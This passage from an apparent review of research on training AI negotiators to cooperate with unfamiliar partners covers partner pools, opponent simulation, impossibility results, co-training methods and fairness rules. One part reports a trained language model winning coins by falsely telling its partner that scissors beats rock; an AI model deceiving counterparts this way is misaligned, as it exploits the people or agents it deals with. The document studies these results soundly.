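A good test set needs conventions that lie between those in the pool, some outside their range, and some of another kind, such as taking turns. No rule in the table does well in every row, but a researcher who tested only steady partners would conclude that the complement rule had solved the problem.

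Switching the partner midway through a game, as in the last row, shows whether the agent keeps checking its first judgement of its partner. Partners in the training pool never change during a game, so an agent can earn a perfect training score without rechecking.

Removing the agent's memory tests whether it uses the partner's past behaviour at all. Without memory, the scores of both adaptive rules with the pool fall from 48.3 to 33.3, while the averaging agent's score stays the same. Erasing a trained network's memory may also disrupt it in other ways, so it would be fairer to compare it with a second agent trained without memory. A researcher could also give the agent the history of a game with a different partner. An agent that infers its partner's convention should then respond as if it were playing with the partner in that history.

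Finally, it helps to compare the agent with the best policy that treats all partners alike and with the best response to each partner, and to report the share of the gap between these two benchmarks that the agent closes. With the pool, the inferring agent closes (48.3 − 33.3) / (50 − 33.3), or 90%. A plain average over held-out partners can mislead, because an averaging agent looks nearly perfect if most of them demand 5. Renting (2025), in *Learning in automated negotiation*, found a similar problem in negotiation tournaments, where an agent's average payoff depends on which other agents take part. An average also can't show a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

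### Choosing among trained strategies

One way to encourage inference is to give an agent several complete strategies and train it to choose among them. *Prosocial or Selfish?* tried this with contracts of six clauses, where the two sides had to agree on whether to include each clause. It trained four negotiators, two selfish and two prosocial. The prosocial ones kept their points only if the deal was Pareto-optimal and gave both sides a positive score. Within each type, one negotiator had trained with a selfish partner and the other with a prosocial one.

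The four negotiators differed enough for the choice to matter. The two selfish ones reached a deal with each other in only 59% of games, compared with 88% and 92% with their own training partners.

At each turn, a fifth network, the meta-agent, received the offers that all four negotiators would make and picked one. It trained against the same four in random order, and its reward was the two sides' combined score. After training, it made the same sequence of choices with every opponent, starting with selfish offers and becoming more generous. The study concludes that the meta-agent learned just one policy, and suggests that an opponent's character is hard to recognise in the first few moves.

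Judging by the published scores, another reason may be that recognizing the opponent would have gained very little. The meta-agent and its opponents had an average combined score of 1.24. Always using the prosocial agent that had trained with a prosocial partner would have given 1.21, and choosing the best published pairing for each opponent about 1.28. A gain of 0.04 is a weak training signal for learning a more complicated policy. In games with 38 people, the meta-agent scored 0.57 for itself, no better than the four fixed agents, which scored between 0.57 and 0.61.

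In *Automated Configuration and Usage of Strategy Portfolios for Bargaining*, the agent chooses its strategy before the negotiation begins. A selector bases the choice on the bargaining problem and the opponent's record in earlier encounters. It uses the average and variability of four measures from that record: how long agreement took, how far the opponent conceded, how generous its average offer was, and how well the agent's default strategy did.

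The method builds its strategies one at a time. In each setting, a candidate's score is the higher of its own payoff and the payoff of the strategy the selector would already choose. A candidate can therefore improve its score only by doing well where the existing strategies do badly. This is a kind of diversity objective, applied to the agent's own replies rather than to its partners.

The table compares the selector with a perfect one that always picks the best available strategy. Payoffs run from 0 to 1.

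| Strategies available | Training: selector | Training: perfect choice | Held-out: selector | Held-out: perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.815 | 0.815 | 0.742 | 0.742 |
| 2 | 0.865 | 0.870 | 0.785 | 0.824 |
| 3 | 0.869 | 0.875 | 0.776 | 0.832 |
| 4 | 0.868 | 0.879 | 0.784 | 0.840 |

The selector closes 83% to 91% of the gap between the default strategy and a perfect choice on the training settings, but only 38% to 52% on the held-out settings. The strategies themselves remain useful, since a perfect choice among them gains even more with held-out opponents than with familiar ones. The ability to tell which strategy an opponent calls for transfers poorly. However, the held-out settings also used new bargaining problems, so unfamiliar opponents may explain only part of the drop.

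Even the held-out gain is slightly overstated. The four-strategy selector gained 0.042 over the default strategy, which was the best of the four in training, but only 0.030 over another strategy that scored higher on the held-out settings (0.754).

In these results, the selector already knew each opponent's record. In a tournament where it had to collect the records itself, the agent used its default strategy for the first two encounters with each opponent and then chose among three strategies. It won with an average of 0.788, against the runner-up's 0.752. It had averaged only 0.776 with three strategies and full records, so at least 0.012 of its tournament score must be due to differences between the two set-ups or to chance. The agent never revises its choice during a negotiation, and with a stranger it plays the default. The method also has no safeguard against an opponent that learns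 to exploit it.

A single network can fail to adapt to its opponent because it receives too little information about them. Renting trained one against four simple programs, and it did well with all of them on bargaining problems it had never seen. When the training pool also included 14 programs from a 2022 competition, the network did much worse with every opponent, including the simple ones it had previously outperformed. Its inputs covered only each side's last offer, how often each side had offered each option, and the time left. Renting thinks these inputs were too limited for the network to learn the opponents' characteristics.

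That would fit an agent forced to average over a more varied pool, but the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. Many of the competition programs hold out until close to the deadline, which makes it hard for a learner to discover that waiting is worthwhile. Both training runs also had the same number of steps, so the agent trained on the larger pool played fewer games against each opponent. Training the same network with a full record of past offers would show how much the missing information mattered.

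### Simulating the opponent

A language model can try to infer an opponent's behaviour without further training by reading transcripts of earlier negotiations. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, tested this in repeated negotiations over a price and over an exchange of resources. They first proved that no single policy is the best response to every opponent in these games. For any policy, there is an opponent against which it earns at most 1/M of what the best response would, where M is the number of possible messages. One such opponent makes a deal only after one particular message, so the bound has little relevance to ordinary negotiators.

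Liu and colleagues' experiments give a more practical reason to adapt. The team gave models seven different instructions, such as to be cunning, to value fairness or to repay like with like, and none did best against all the others. But giving a model its past transcripts was not enough to make it adapt. When two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiated 20 times and could consult the earlier games, their results mostly stayed where they started.

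The method that Liu and colleagues propose adds explicit simulation before each move:

1. A second language model reads the past negotiations, summarises how the opponent behaves, and plays its part. Where it is unsure, it leans towards responses that favour the agent, which encourages the agent to try new things.
2. The agent writes down several different strategies, five by default, and turns each into a possible next move.
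3. For each move, the two models play out the rest of the negotiation.
4. The agent makes the move with the best simulated result.

Liu and colleagues also prove that when an agent plans against an imperfect model of its opponent, its loss grows at most in proportion to the sum of the model's prediction errors at each turn. A slightly wrong model should therefore cause a limited loss, provided that it stays accurate in the situations the agent's new moves create, which may be rare in past transcripts.

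The researchers compared several methods using Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3, with two roles in each game. Simulation brought the largest gain over the plain model in 11 of the 12 comparisons, though some of its leads were well within the margin of error. For Qwen3 as a seller, simulation brought a gain of 18.5, compared with 18.1 when a model rated the possible moves without simulating the opponent. For Qwen3 as a buyer, the gains were 10.0 with simulation and 4.1 with rating alone, but simulation's gain fell to 1.6 when the possible moves were ordinary samples rather than moves based on different strategies. Having good options to choose from seems to matter about as much as predicting the opponent. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may adapt better unaided.

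In the price game, the seller's cost was 43 and the buyer's limit was 63, so any deal between those prices divided the same 20 units. A better result for one side therefore doesn't mean that the pair recovered more surplus. The resource exchange is more informative because trades can increase the total, which was highest when both sides used simulation. This is encouraging given how badly two complement rules do together, but it comes from one game between language models, which may already share many habits.

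A simulator can also start with much narrower experience. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) trains a sequence model on 200,000 games of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between random agents. The agent then uses the model to simulate 15 rounds ahead before choosing a move. Random agents have no conventions, so a simulator like this would have to learn conventions from later games.

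Liu and colleagues base their method on smooth fictitious play, in which a player responds, with some randomness, to the average of everything its opponent has done. In simple games, this guarantees that the player's average payoff eventually matches what the best fixed policy would have earned against the opponent's actual moves. The guarantee is weak because the best fixed policy can itself do poorly. Against the partner that alternates between 7 and 3, the best fixed demand is 7, which earns 3.5 a round and recovers half the surplus. An agent that noticed the pattern would earn 5 a round and recover all of the surplus. A language model reading the transcript might well notice the pattern, but an agent can meet the guarantee without doing so.

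### Why no method can work with every partner

No amount of memory or simulation can make an agent succeed with every possible partner. Loftin and Oliehoek's first example is a partner who never forgives a wrong choice. Alice can choose one of two actions, and Bob has a matching reply to each that gives a payoff of 2. One version of Bob makes the matching reply as long as Alice always chooses her first action, and the other does so as long as she always chooses her second. After one wrong choice, either version switches permanently to a reply that gives a payoff of 1. Alice could earn 2 with either Bob if she knew which one she faced, but she has to guess on her first move, so she can guarantee herself only 1.5 on average. A negotiator who walks away for good after an insulting opening offer creates the same problem.

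Loftin and Oliehoek show that no learning algorithm always does as well as the best fixed action, even with forgiving partners, on whom early mistakes have no lasting effect. With such a partner, if Alice sticks to one action from now on, her long-run average reward doesn't depend on what she did before. In their proof, the players each choose one of N actions and earn 1 if they match, and her partner Bob knows Alice's algorithm.

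If Alice's algorithm eventually settles on one action, Bob plays at random until she has probably settled. From then on he matches only an action that she was unlikely to settle on. If her algorithm never stops exploring, Bob predicts how long she will try each action, plays at random for that long, and would start to match her only afterwards. She always gives up too early to find out. Algorithms that might do either lose at least

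½ × ((N − 2)/N)²

per round, less an arbitrarily small margin. With nine actions that is 0.30 out of a possible 1, and it approaches 0.5 as N grows.

This is a worst-case result. The Bob in the proof gains nothing by behaving this way in a game with a shared goal, and against some algorithms no computer program could carry out his strategy. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether an algorithm could succeed with every forgiving partner that is itself a program.

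The underlying difficulty also arises with ordinary partners. Learning algorithms for this setting usually assume they can judge a strategy by trying it for a limited time. A partner that uses fictitious play, responding to the average of everything the agent has done, breaks this assumption. Suppose the agent has demanded 5 in each of ten rounds and now switches to 7. The partner drops its demand from 5 to 3 after seven failed rounds. If the agent had demanded 5 for a hundred rounds, the partner would take 67 failed rounds to do so. In that case, an agent that tested the new demand for 20 rounds would wrongly conclude that this partner never yields.

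Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that partners adapt only for sensible reasons. In *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations of Socially Rational Agents*, Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024) apply this idea to games, including division games, in which players may have different, private payoffs. They assume that each member of the population earns nearly as much as it would have by repeating its best single action against the moves its partner made. They also assume that any two members do about as well together as they would in some Pareto-optimal equilibrium.

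A stranger can still fail with such a population. Its members might use their first k moves as a handshake that communicates their private preferences, then play the equilibrium they have agreed on for those preferences. If a stranger gets the handshake wrong, they switch to a cautious learning rule. With N actions there are N²ᵏ possible openings. If the stranger has seen M of them in records of past games, it fails with probability

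(1 − 1/Nᵏ) × (1 − M/N²ᵏ).

With nine possible demands and a two-move handshake, there are 6,561 openings. A stranger with no records fails 98.8% of the time, and one that has seen half the openings fails 49% of the time. The members have a convention that an outsider can't work out by reasoning alone. Unlike the agents with passwords in the earlier example, they aren't sabotaging anyone.

The agent therefore needs some prior experience of a population's conventions, either from records or from a training pool that resembles the population. Loftin and colleagues show that it needs less when its partners are rational. Their agent imitates a member of the population for the opening rounds, long enough to pass the handshake and learn the partner's preferences. It then commits to a strategy whose best reply leaves the partner about as well off as before, and a rational partner will learn to make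 that reply or a better one. The amount of data the agent needs depends on the length of the opening, not of the whole game, but it still grows exponentially with that length.

The guarantee has a serious gap for a bargainer because it covers only the partner's payoff. It compares that payoff with the partner's payoff in its worst Pareto-optimal equilibrium, which is 1 unit out of 10 in the demand game. A pair that split the money equally but reached a deal in only one round out of five would meet this standard.

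## Language-model negotiators trained against fixed, pooled and co-evolving partners

Most of the agents described so far began training unable to bargain. A language model can already make an offer, give a reason for it and recognise a refusal, so reinforcement learning only changes how it uses these abilities. Its training partner is usually another language model. Researchers have used one frozen model, several frozen models, or a second model that learns at the same time, and their results conflict on how well each prepares an agent to bargain with strangers.

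### Learning from deal outcomes

Many of these studies use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same negotiation:

1. The model negotiates over one problem several times, often four or eight.
2. A program works out the model's payoff from each result, with zero for no deal.
3. The program subtracts the group's average payoff from each payoff and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is called the advantage.
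4. Training makes the words that the model wrote in above-average negotiations more likely, and those it wrote in below-average ones less likely. The partner's words don't count.

With payoffs of 0, 4, 6 and 6, the average is 4 and the advantages are −1.63, 0, 0.82 and 0.82, so the failed negotiation has the largest effect. If all four attempts earn the same payoff, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

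### One frozen counterpart

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, to haggle over goods listed on Craigslist and Amazon. The models first imitated negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1, then practised against a frozen GPT-4.1. The researchers chose a frozen partner so that the same tactic would earn the same reward throughout training, and to prevent two learning agents from drifting together into a useless way of bargaining.

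Imitation roughly doubled the share of the surplus that the models captured but lowered their deal rate. Reinforcement learning then raised the deal rate again, but part of the gain in share was lost. Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which didn't distinguish a sensible refusal from a bad acceptance, and recommend training against more varied opponents in future work.

The study usefully reports deal rates and shares separately. In haggling over a single price, the deal rate in feasible negotiations is a fair estimate of the surplus recovered, while a larger share for one side is only a transfer from the other.

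*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* reports striking transfer from a single frozen partner, but for one side's gain. It trained a 30-billion-parameter buyer against a frozen copy of the same model, which acted as the seller of 802 Amazon products. If a deal was possible, the buyer's reward was

(budget − price) / (budget − seller's cost).

In a negotiation over a cologne, the trained buyer had a budget of $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24. The buyer opened at $10, told the seller it could go no higher than $30, and bought the cologne at that price. It scored 0.79.

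The buyer learned this style in stages. Its opening offers fell quickly over the first 12 rounds of training, until the seller began to walk away. Between rounds 20 and 30 it opened slightly higher, and the two sides began reaching deals again. Its opening offers then fell again, but about 90% of negotiations still ended in a deal. The table compares the trained buyer with GPT-5.4, which had no special training, on 128 new products.

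| Seller | Trained buyer: deals | Trained buyer: reward | GPT-5.4 buyer: deals | GPT-5.4 buyer: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training seller | 92.0% | 0.766 | 91.8% | 0.402 |
| Training seller, told to beg | 76.6% | 0.695 | 89.3% | 0.380 |
| GPT-5.4, not met in training | 75.0% | 0.408 | 91.4% | 0.182 |

With the unfamiliar seller, the trained buyer's reward was more than twice that of the GPT-5.4 buyer. But it closed only 75.0% of deals, compared with 91.4% for the GPT-5.4 buyer, so the two sides together recovered less. By that measure, the trained buyer was a worse partner for this seller than GPT-5.4.

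The buyer's lead is also somewhat uncertain. In the test with GPT-5.4 as seller, the trained buyer's published reward over all games and its published share in agreed deals are both 0.408. They can't both be right if a quarter of the games failed. If 0.408 covers only agreed deals, the trained buyer averaged 0.31 over all games. The same correction gives the GPT-5.4 buyer 0.17, so the trained buyer still leads, but by a smaller margin.

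In the begging test, the seller was the same model with an added instruction to plead desperately. The trained buyer's deal rate fell by 15 points, but the untrained version's fell by 14, so the weakness was probably there before training rather than a result of overfitting to the training partner's manner.

Opening with an aggressive offer doesn't necessarily lead to fewer deals. In a tournament that Bergemann and colleagues ran between five models from 2025, OpenAI's o3 captured the largest share of the surplus and closed the most deals. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs, and it then conceded faster than any of them.

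An agent trained against a frozen partner can also learn a trick that works only on that partner. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B. In their game, each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values the coins on offer more. The small model sometimes claimed that scissors beats rock and that it should therefore have the coins. The larger model, running with low reasoning effort, accepted this.

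A milder alternative to varying the partner is to vary its circumstances. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, trained a seller to negotiate with several buyers at once. Each buyer has a private budget, and the seller can't send enough messages to bargain fully with all of them. They report that the trained seller's skills carried over to new budget ranges and to buyers with unfamiliar negotiating styles.

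Its main measure is the seller's own surplus, which rises both when the seller finds a buyer willing to pay more and when it gets a higher price from the same buyer. If the seller's cost is 20 and two buyers would pay up to 30 and 50, a deal with the second creates 30 units of joint surplus instead of 10. Getting that buyer to pay 45 instead of 35 only transfers 10 units from the buyer to the seller. The trained seller improved at both, so some of its gain probably came from larger joint surplus.

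### Two roles that learn together

Wang and colleagues argue that freezing the partner is the problem. Their method, Isolated Bilateral Reinforcement Learning (IB-RL), trains a separate model for each side of the negotiation. One round of training works like this:

1. Decide who meets whom. With probability 0.7, both roles use their current models. With probability 0.2, the first role meets a frozen earlier version of the second, and with probability 0.1 the second meets an earlier version of the first.
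2. Let the chosen models negotiate several times over each problem.
3. Score every conversation twice, once for each role.
4. Calculate each role's advantages from its own rewards only.
5. Update each model on its own words, with its own optimiser and on its own schedule. Earlier versions stay frozen.

IB-RL takes its use of past versions from systems such as AlphaStar, but it has no exploiters, and each role's past versions come from a single training run. In Deal or No Deal, each model's reward is its own points minus a penalty for invalid moves. Both models are also told in their instructions that a moderate deal is better than none.

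Wang and colleagues found that keeping rewards separate mattered a great deal in a sales task where one model phones another that plays a potential car buyer. When both models received the same reward, they developed habits that raised their shared score but didn't help with new customers. Success with held-out customers fell from 89.6% to 38.0%. When the models kept their own rewards but their advantages were calculated from a joint average, success was 78.8%.

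The paper calls the weakness of frozen-partner training the static-counterpart mismatch. It defines this as

J(training partner) − J(held-out partners),

where J is the agent's average reward and the second term also averages over held-out partners. Suppose an agent earns 7 when its partner gives way early and 3 when it doesn't. If the training partner gives way in half the games and held-out partners do so in a tenth, the agent's average drops from 5 to 3.4, for a mismatch of 1.6. Wang and colleagues prove that the mismatch equals the covariance between the agent's reward in a training game and how unlikely that game would be with the held-out partners. This describes overfitting precisely, but measuring it still requires the held-out partners.

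### Deal or No Deal with unfamiliar models

Wang and colleagues tested their agents on 1,000 Deal or No Deal problems with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, neither of which had been a training partner for the co-trained agents. Each cell below gives the agreement rate, the joint value of agreed deals, and their product, which approximates the surplus recovered.

| Agent and training partner | With GLM-5.2 | With DeepSeek V4 Pro | With training partner | With its own copy |
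|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, frozen Qwen | 79.4%, 0.741, 59% | 59.6%, 0.750, 45% | 89.7%, 0.782, 70% | 56.3%, 0.802, 45% |
| 9B, frozen DeepSeek | 88.4%, 0.848, 75% | 86.4%, 0.873, 75% | Same as left | 46.2%, 0.848, 39% |
| 9B, first co-trained agent | 94.8%, 0.854, 81% | 98.4%, 0.870, 86% | 97.4%, 0.892, 87% | 71.9%, 0.893, 64% |
| 9B, second co-trained agent | 92.9%, 0.858, 80% | 92.7%, 0.831, 77% | 97.4%, 0.892, 87% | 70.6%, 0.896, 63% |
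| 4B, frozen Qwen | 43.1%, 0.800, 34% | 52.3%, 0.814, 43% | 86.5%, 0.659, 57% | 17.9%, 0.679, 12% |
| 4B, frozen DeepSeek | 40.6%, 0.870, 35% | 56.7%, 0.874, 50% | Same as left | 37.3%, 0.698, 26% |
| 4B, first co-trained agent | 65.7%, 0.810, 53% | 72.3%, 0.889, 64% | 51.7%, 0.814, 42% | 64.4%, 0.466, 30% |
| 4B, second co-trained agent | 58.9%, 0.768, 45% | 64.9%, 0.764, 50% | 51.7%, 0.814, 42% | 62.8%, 0.495, 31% |

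The first 9B co-trained agent recovers about 81% of the surplus with GLM-5.2 and 86% with DeepSeek. The agent trained on a frozen Qwen recovers 59% with GLM-5.2 and 45% with DeepSeek. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek recover about 80% when they play each other, and DeepSeek recovers 70% with a copy of itself. So DeepSeek being easy to agree with doesn't fully explain the co-trained agent's high score with it.

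It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the partner's learning. Replacing the frozen Qwen with a frozen DeepSeek raises the surplus recovered with GLM-5.2 from 59% to 75%, and co-training adds another five or six points. Most of the difference could therefore come from practising with a more capable partner, since Qwen also became more capable during co-training.

Another problem for the comparison is that part of the DeepSeek-trained agent's disadvantage must come from incomplete learning, not from learning DeepSeek's habits too well. With DeepSeek itself, it averaged 0.53 of the value of owning every item, counting failures as zero, while the two co-trained agents, which had never met DeepSeek, both averaged 0.57. An agent that had learned a best response to DeepSeek would have earned at least 0.57.

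The same calculation gives the mismatch as Wang and colleagues define it, and the result is less tidy than their summary of it.

| 9B agent | Own return with training partner | Average own return with held-out partners | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Qwen | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Frozen DeepSeek | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| First co-trained | 0.55 | 0.56 | −0.01 |
| Second co-trained | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.19 |

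The agent trained against frozen Qwen overfitted badly, but the one trained against frozen DeepSeek hardly did, at least with GLM-5.2, its only held-out partner. Wang and colleagues base their case against the second agent on its games with a copy of itself, where agreement dropped from 86.4% to 46.2%. The drop shows that the agent can't deal with another like itself, which is a serious fault, but these games don't meet their definition of a held-out test.

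### Habits that belong to one pair

The two 9B co-trained agents agree with each other in 97.4% of games, but with copies of themselves in only about 71.3% on average. Each agent had trained with the other, so its own copy was a stranger. Some of what the agents learned was therefore how to deal with one particular partner.

Their division of the items looks like a convention. In agreed deals, the second agent gets 81% of the value it would have had from owning everything, and the first gets 56%. This uneven split can't fully explain why copies of the same agent fail to agree. Two copies of the second agent might clash because both are used to the larger share, but two copies of the first fail about as often. The pair must also have adapted to each other in some other way, perhaps in when to concede or how to confirm a deal. When copies do agree, their deals are as efficient as the pair's,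 with a joint value of about 0.89, so nearly all the lost surplus comes from failed deals.

The smaller models don't show this pattern. The 4B pair agreed in only 51.7% of games, less often than either agent did with its own copy or with the two unfamiliar models. Pair-specific habits may appear only once both models play well enough for each to benefit from learning how the other plays.

Wang and colleagues did not pair agents from separate IB-RL runs, which is the usual cross-play test. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are general models that had not trained on this game, so they had no convention from joint training to stick to. Two co-trained agents from different runs, each used to getting the larger share, might do much worse together than either does with GLM-5.2.

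### Three frozen customers

Training against a pool of several frozen models failed when Wang and colleagues tried it in the sales task, although it seems an obvious compromise between one frozen partner and a learning one.

The sales agent tries to persuade the customer to accept a follow-up contact on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service. In the test, GPT-5.5 played 500 different customers, and each agent called every customer three times. The published success rate counts a customer as a success if at least one of the three calls worked. Wang and colleagues also give the proportions of customers with at least two successes and with all three. The average of the three proportions is the success rate per call.

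| Training partner for the 9B sales agent | At least one success in three calls | Success per call |
|---|---|---|
| None, imitation of real calls only | 62.8% | 29.9% |
| Pool of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Qwen-3.5-122B | 64.2% | 31.5% |
| Frozen 9B Qwen customer | 78.8% | 42.9% |
| Frozen DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.6% | 52.9% |
| Co-trained customer | 89.6% | 58.9% |

The pool included DeepSeek V4 Pro, and training with DeepSeek alone produced a much better agent than training with the pool. During training, the pool-trained agent's average return was 0.41 with DeepSeek, 0.34 with GLM-5.2 and 0.33 with Qwen. Wang and colleagues suggest that what the agent learned from the other two models interfered with the strategy it was learning with DeepSeek. They conclude that training with varied partners doesn't replace training with a partner that gradually changes.

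This result is a warning against assuming that more partners must help, and it resembles Renting's, where a network did worse with every opponent after its pool grew. But an agent that merely averaged over its customers should still have learned things that work with all of them, such as answering a question before asking for a contact. A gain of less than two percentage points per call looks more like training that had barely begun to take effect. The agent made almost 4,000 training calls to each of the three customers. If the other runs had a similar total, it practiced with each customer only a third as much as the agents in those runs practiced with their single customer.

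The pool was also quite unlike those in fictitious co-play. It had three strong models but no beginners or earlier checkpoints, and nobody had checked whether the three called for different sales tactics. The task has no surplus to divide. It measures the seller's success by whether the customer says yes, so a customer who gives in to pressure counts the same as one who benefits. Without a similar test in Deal or No Deal, the result is weak evidence about bargaining.

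Comparing a frozen Qwen customer with a learning one is more informative because both start from a model trained to imitate real calls. Letting the customer learn raised success per call from 42.9% to 58.9%. The customer was rewarded for behaving realistically, not for resisting the sale, so this gain doesn't depend on the two models having opposed goals.

After training, the co-trained sales agent did best with the held-out simulated customers, but testing with only one fixed customer would not have shown this. In that test, the agent's success rose and then fell during co-training, while the success of the agent trained on a frozen customer rose and levelled off.

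### What past checkpoints contribute

IB-RL mixes past versions of each model into training, but it is unclear from the results whether this helps, because Wang and colleagues removed them only together with the staggered update schedule. After about 25 rounds of training without either, the sales agent fell back on repetitive phrases and its reward collapsed. The researchers stopped the run at round 39 of 90.

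Piche and colleagues tested the use of past versions by itself, in games about splitting items. Their agents play most games with the current version of themselves and some with a frozen earlier one. One game, Trust-and-Split, uses the rock-paper-scissors hands described above. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sends one message, and then both demand a number of coins. If the demands total more than the coins available, each player gets a share in proportion to its demand.

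Unlike the Nash demand game, this game has no failed deals, but the players lose surplus when coins go to the one who values them less. With ten coins, giving them all to the player with the winning hand creates 100 points. If both demand everything, they get five coins each, worth 50 and 5 points, which is only 55% of the possible total. The players swap roles over many rounds, and both gain in the long run by giving up the coins when the other player values them more.

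Ordinary reinforcement learning made every model that Piche and colleagues tried greedy. Their remedy, Advantage Alignment, changes the advantage that an agent learns from. In round t, the agent uses

A₁(t) + βγ × A₂(t) × Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k), summed over earlier rounds k,

where A₁ is its own advantage, A₂ is its partner's, γ gives recent rounds more weight and β sets the strength of the effect. If the agent has recently done better than expected, the extra term rewards actions that help the partner. If it has done worse, the term rewards actions that hurt the partner. The agent learns to repay like with like.

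The table gives average points per player in each round. The second game has three kinds of item and no messages, and its maximum is about 128.

| Training | Trust-and-Split (maximum 50) | Split without messages |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment and past versions | 41.3 | 111.4 |
| Advantage Alignment only | 42.1 | 82.7 |
| Past versions only | 29.0 | 83.5 |
| Greedy play by both players | 27.5 | 82.5 |

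Training against past versions alone left the agents almost as greedy as before. This makes sense because an earlier version of a greedy agent is usually a less practised one, and the best reply to it is still to demand everything. Past versions did help once the agents had a reason to reciprocate, but only in one of these two games.

Each row of trained agents averages only three runs, and two of eight runs of the full method in a larger test also turned greedy, so some of the difference could be luck. But if each run had a one-in-four chance of turning greedy, all three would do so less than 2% of the time.

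Piche and colleagues report both players' points, so their results measure joint surplus. In Trust-and-Split, the reciprocating agents recovered 83% of the joint surplus with their own copies, 82% with separately trained cooperative agents, and 56% with separately trained greedy agents. The study never paired reciprocating agents from different runs, so it doesn't show whether they would trust one another.

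In another experiment, Piche and colleagues trained a new selfish agent against a frozen reciprocating one. The new agent learned to cooperate because its partner retaliated against greed, so frozen partners can teach an agent more than to push or give way. A frozen pool could teach the same lesson if it contained partners that respond to how the agent treats them, unlike those with fixed demands in the earlier examples.

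### Self-play scored by wins

A language model can also stop learning from self-play. In *Breaking the Impasse*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to play both sides of several conversation games. After a while, nearly every game ended the same way, so the advantages shrank to almost nothing and learning stalled.

Their method, Dual-scale Evolutionary Policy Training (DEPT), doesn't evolve a population, despite its name. It watches for this stall and changes the rewards when one appears. It first measures how varied the results are with a number H, which is 1 when wins, draws and losses are equally common and 0 when every game ends the same way. It also compares a short-term and a long-term average of the rewards. If the two are close, a second number, σ, is near 1. The strength of the intervention is

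λ = σ × √(1 − H).

If 90% of games are draws and the rest are evenly divided between wins and losses, H is 0.36. Once the averages settle, λ is 0.80. A high λ reduces the credit for the most common result and increases it for rare ones, which pushes the model to try something else.

In a game about trading resources, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with DEPT won 17.8% of games against GPT-5.1, 36.5% against Gemini 2.5 and 43.7% against Gemini 2.0. The same model trained by ordinary GRPO self-play won 15.2%, 22.0% and 20.4%. In a game about splitting two dollars, the DEPT-trained model won about a third of games against each opponent, while the GRPO-trained model won 27% to 29%. The model had met none of these opponents in training, so DEPT's change to self-play improved its results with strangers.

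But the games reward a model only for finishing ahead. A result of 3 points to 2 counts as a win, while 8 to 9 counts as a loss, even though both players earn far more from it. The win rates therefore measure one side's relative gain and do not measure joint surplus.

The scoring could work against agreement. In the two-dollar game, an equal split and running out of time without a deal both count as draws. If a pair agreed on an equal split every time, H would fall to 0 and λ would rise towards 1. DEPT would then push the model away from this convention, which wastes nothing, just as it would push the model out of a deadlock.

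## What flexibility costs: exploitation by stubborn partners

Much of the training described so far teaches an agent to adapt to partners that won't change. In a division game, this makes deals more likely but also rewards partners for refusing to change. Stastny and colleagues, who coined a name for the clash between agents with different ideas of fairness, studied both effects. They first trained agents that each followed one fairness rule, then built agents that could switch between rules.

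### Fairness rules that favour different deals

The subject here is the asymmetric bargaining problem. A game is a bargaining problem if it has several Pareto-optimal equilibria and the players disagree about which is best. In a symmetric game, whenever the payoffs (a, b) are attainable, so are (b, a), and the players can settle their disagreement by tossing a coin that both can see. Asymmetric games may offer no such obvious compromise.

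In the smallest example, two players choose B or S in every round. If both choose B, the first player earns 4 and the second earns 1. If both choose S, each earns 2. If their choices differ, neither earns anything. Which outcome is fairer depends on the welfare function, a formula that scores an outcome for the pair as a whole:

- The utilitarian function adds the payoffs and favours B, by 5 to 4.
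- The egalitarian function counts only the lower payoff and favours S, by 2 to 1.
- The Nash function multiplies the payoffs and favours a shared coin toss between B and S. The toss gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average, for a product of 4.5, while B or S alone gives 4.

All three functions are impartial, since swapping the players' names leaves the score unchanged. Two designers could therefore choose different functions in good faith and produce agents that never agree. Impartiality still rules out some demands. If the two equilibria had payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial function would favour the second, so an agent that insisted on it would be greedy.

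The larger example is a coin game. Two players move around a grid where two coins appear at a time. Both players must step on a Cooperation coin together to collect it, while only the player of the matching colour can take a Disagreement coin. Their total payoff is highest if they always collect Cooperation coins, but one player gains more from these than the other. A welfare function that penalises inequality therefore lets the disadvantaged player take a Disagreement coin now and then without retaliation.

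### Agents with a single rule

Stastny and colleagues used two learning algorithms, LOLA and amTFT. LOLA adjusts an agent's policy while allowing for how the change will affect its partner's learning, and has no explicit welfare function. amTFT trains a cooperative policy that maximises a chosen welfare function and a punishment policy that minimises the partner's reward. During play, the agent compares what its partner gained from each action with what the partner would have gained from the cooperative action, and punishes the partner for gaining too much.

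The researchers scored each pair under each welfare function in the experiment, on a scale from 0 for failed cooperation to 1 for the best possible result, and kept the higher score. A pair that maximizes either function therefore scores 1, even if it wastes some surplus. For example, two players who always choose S score 1 but collect only 4 of the 5 points available.

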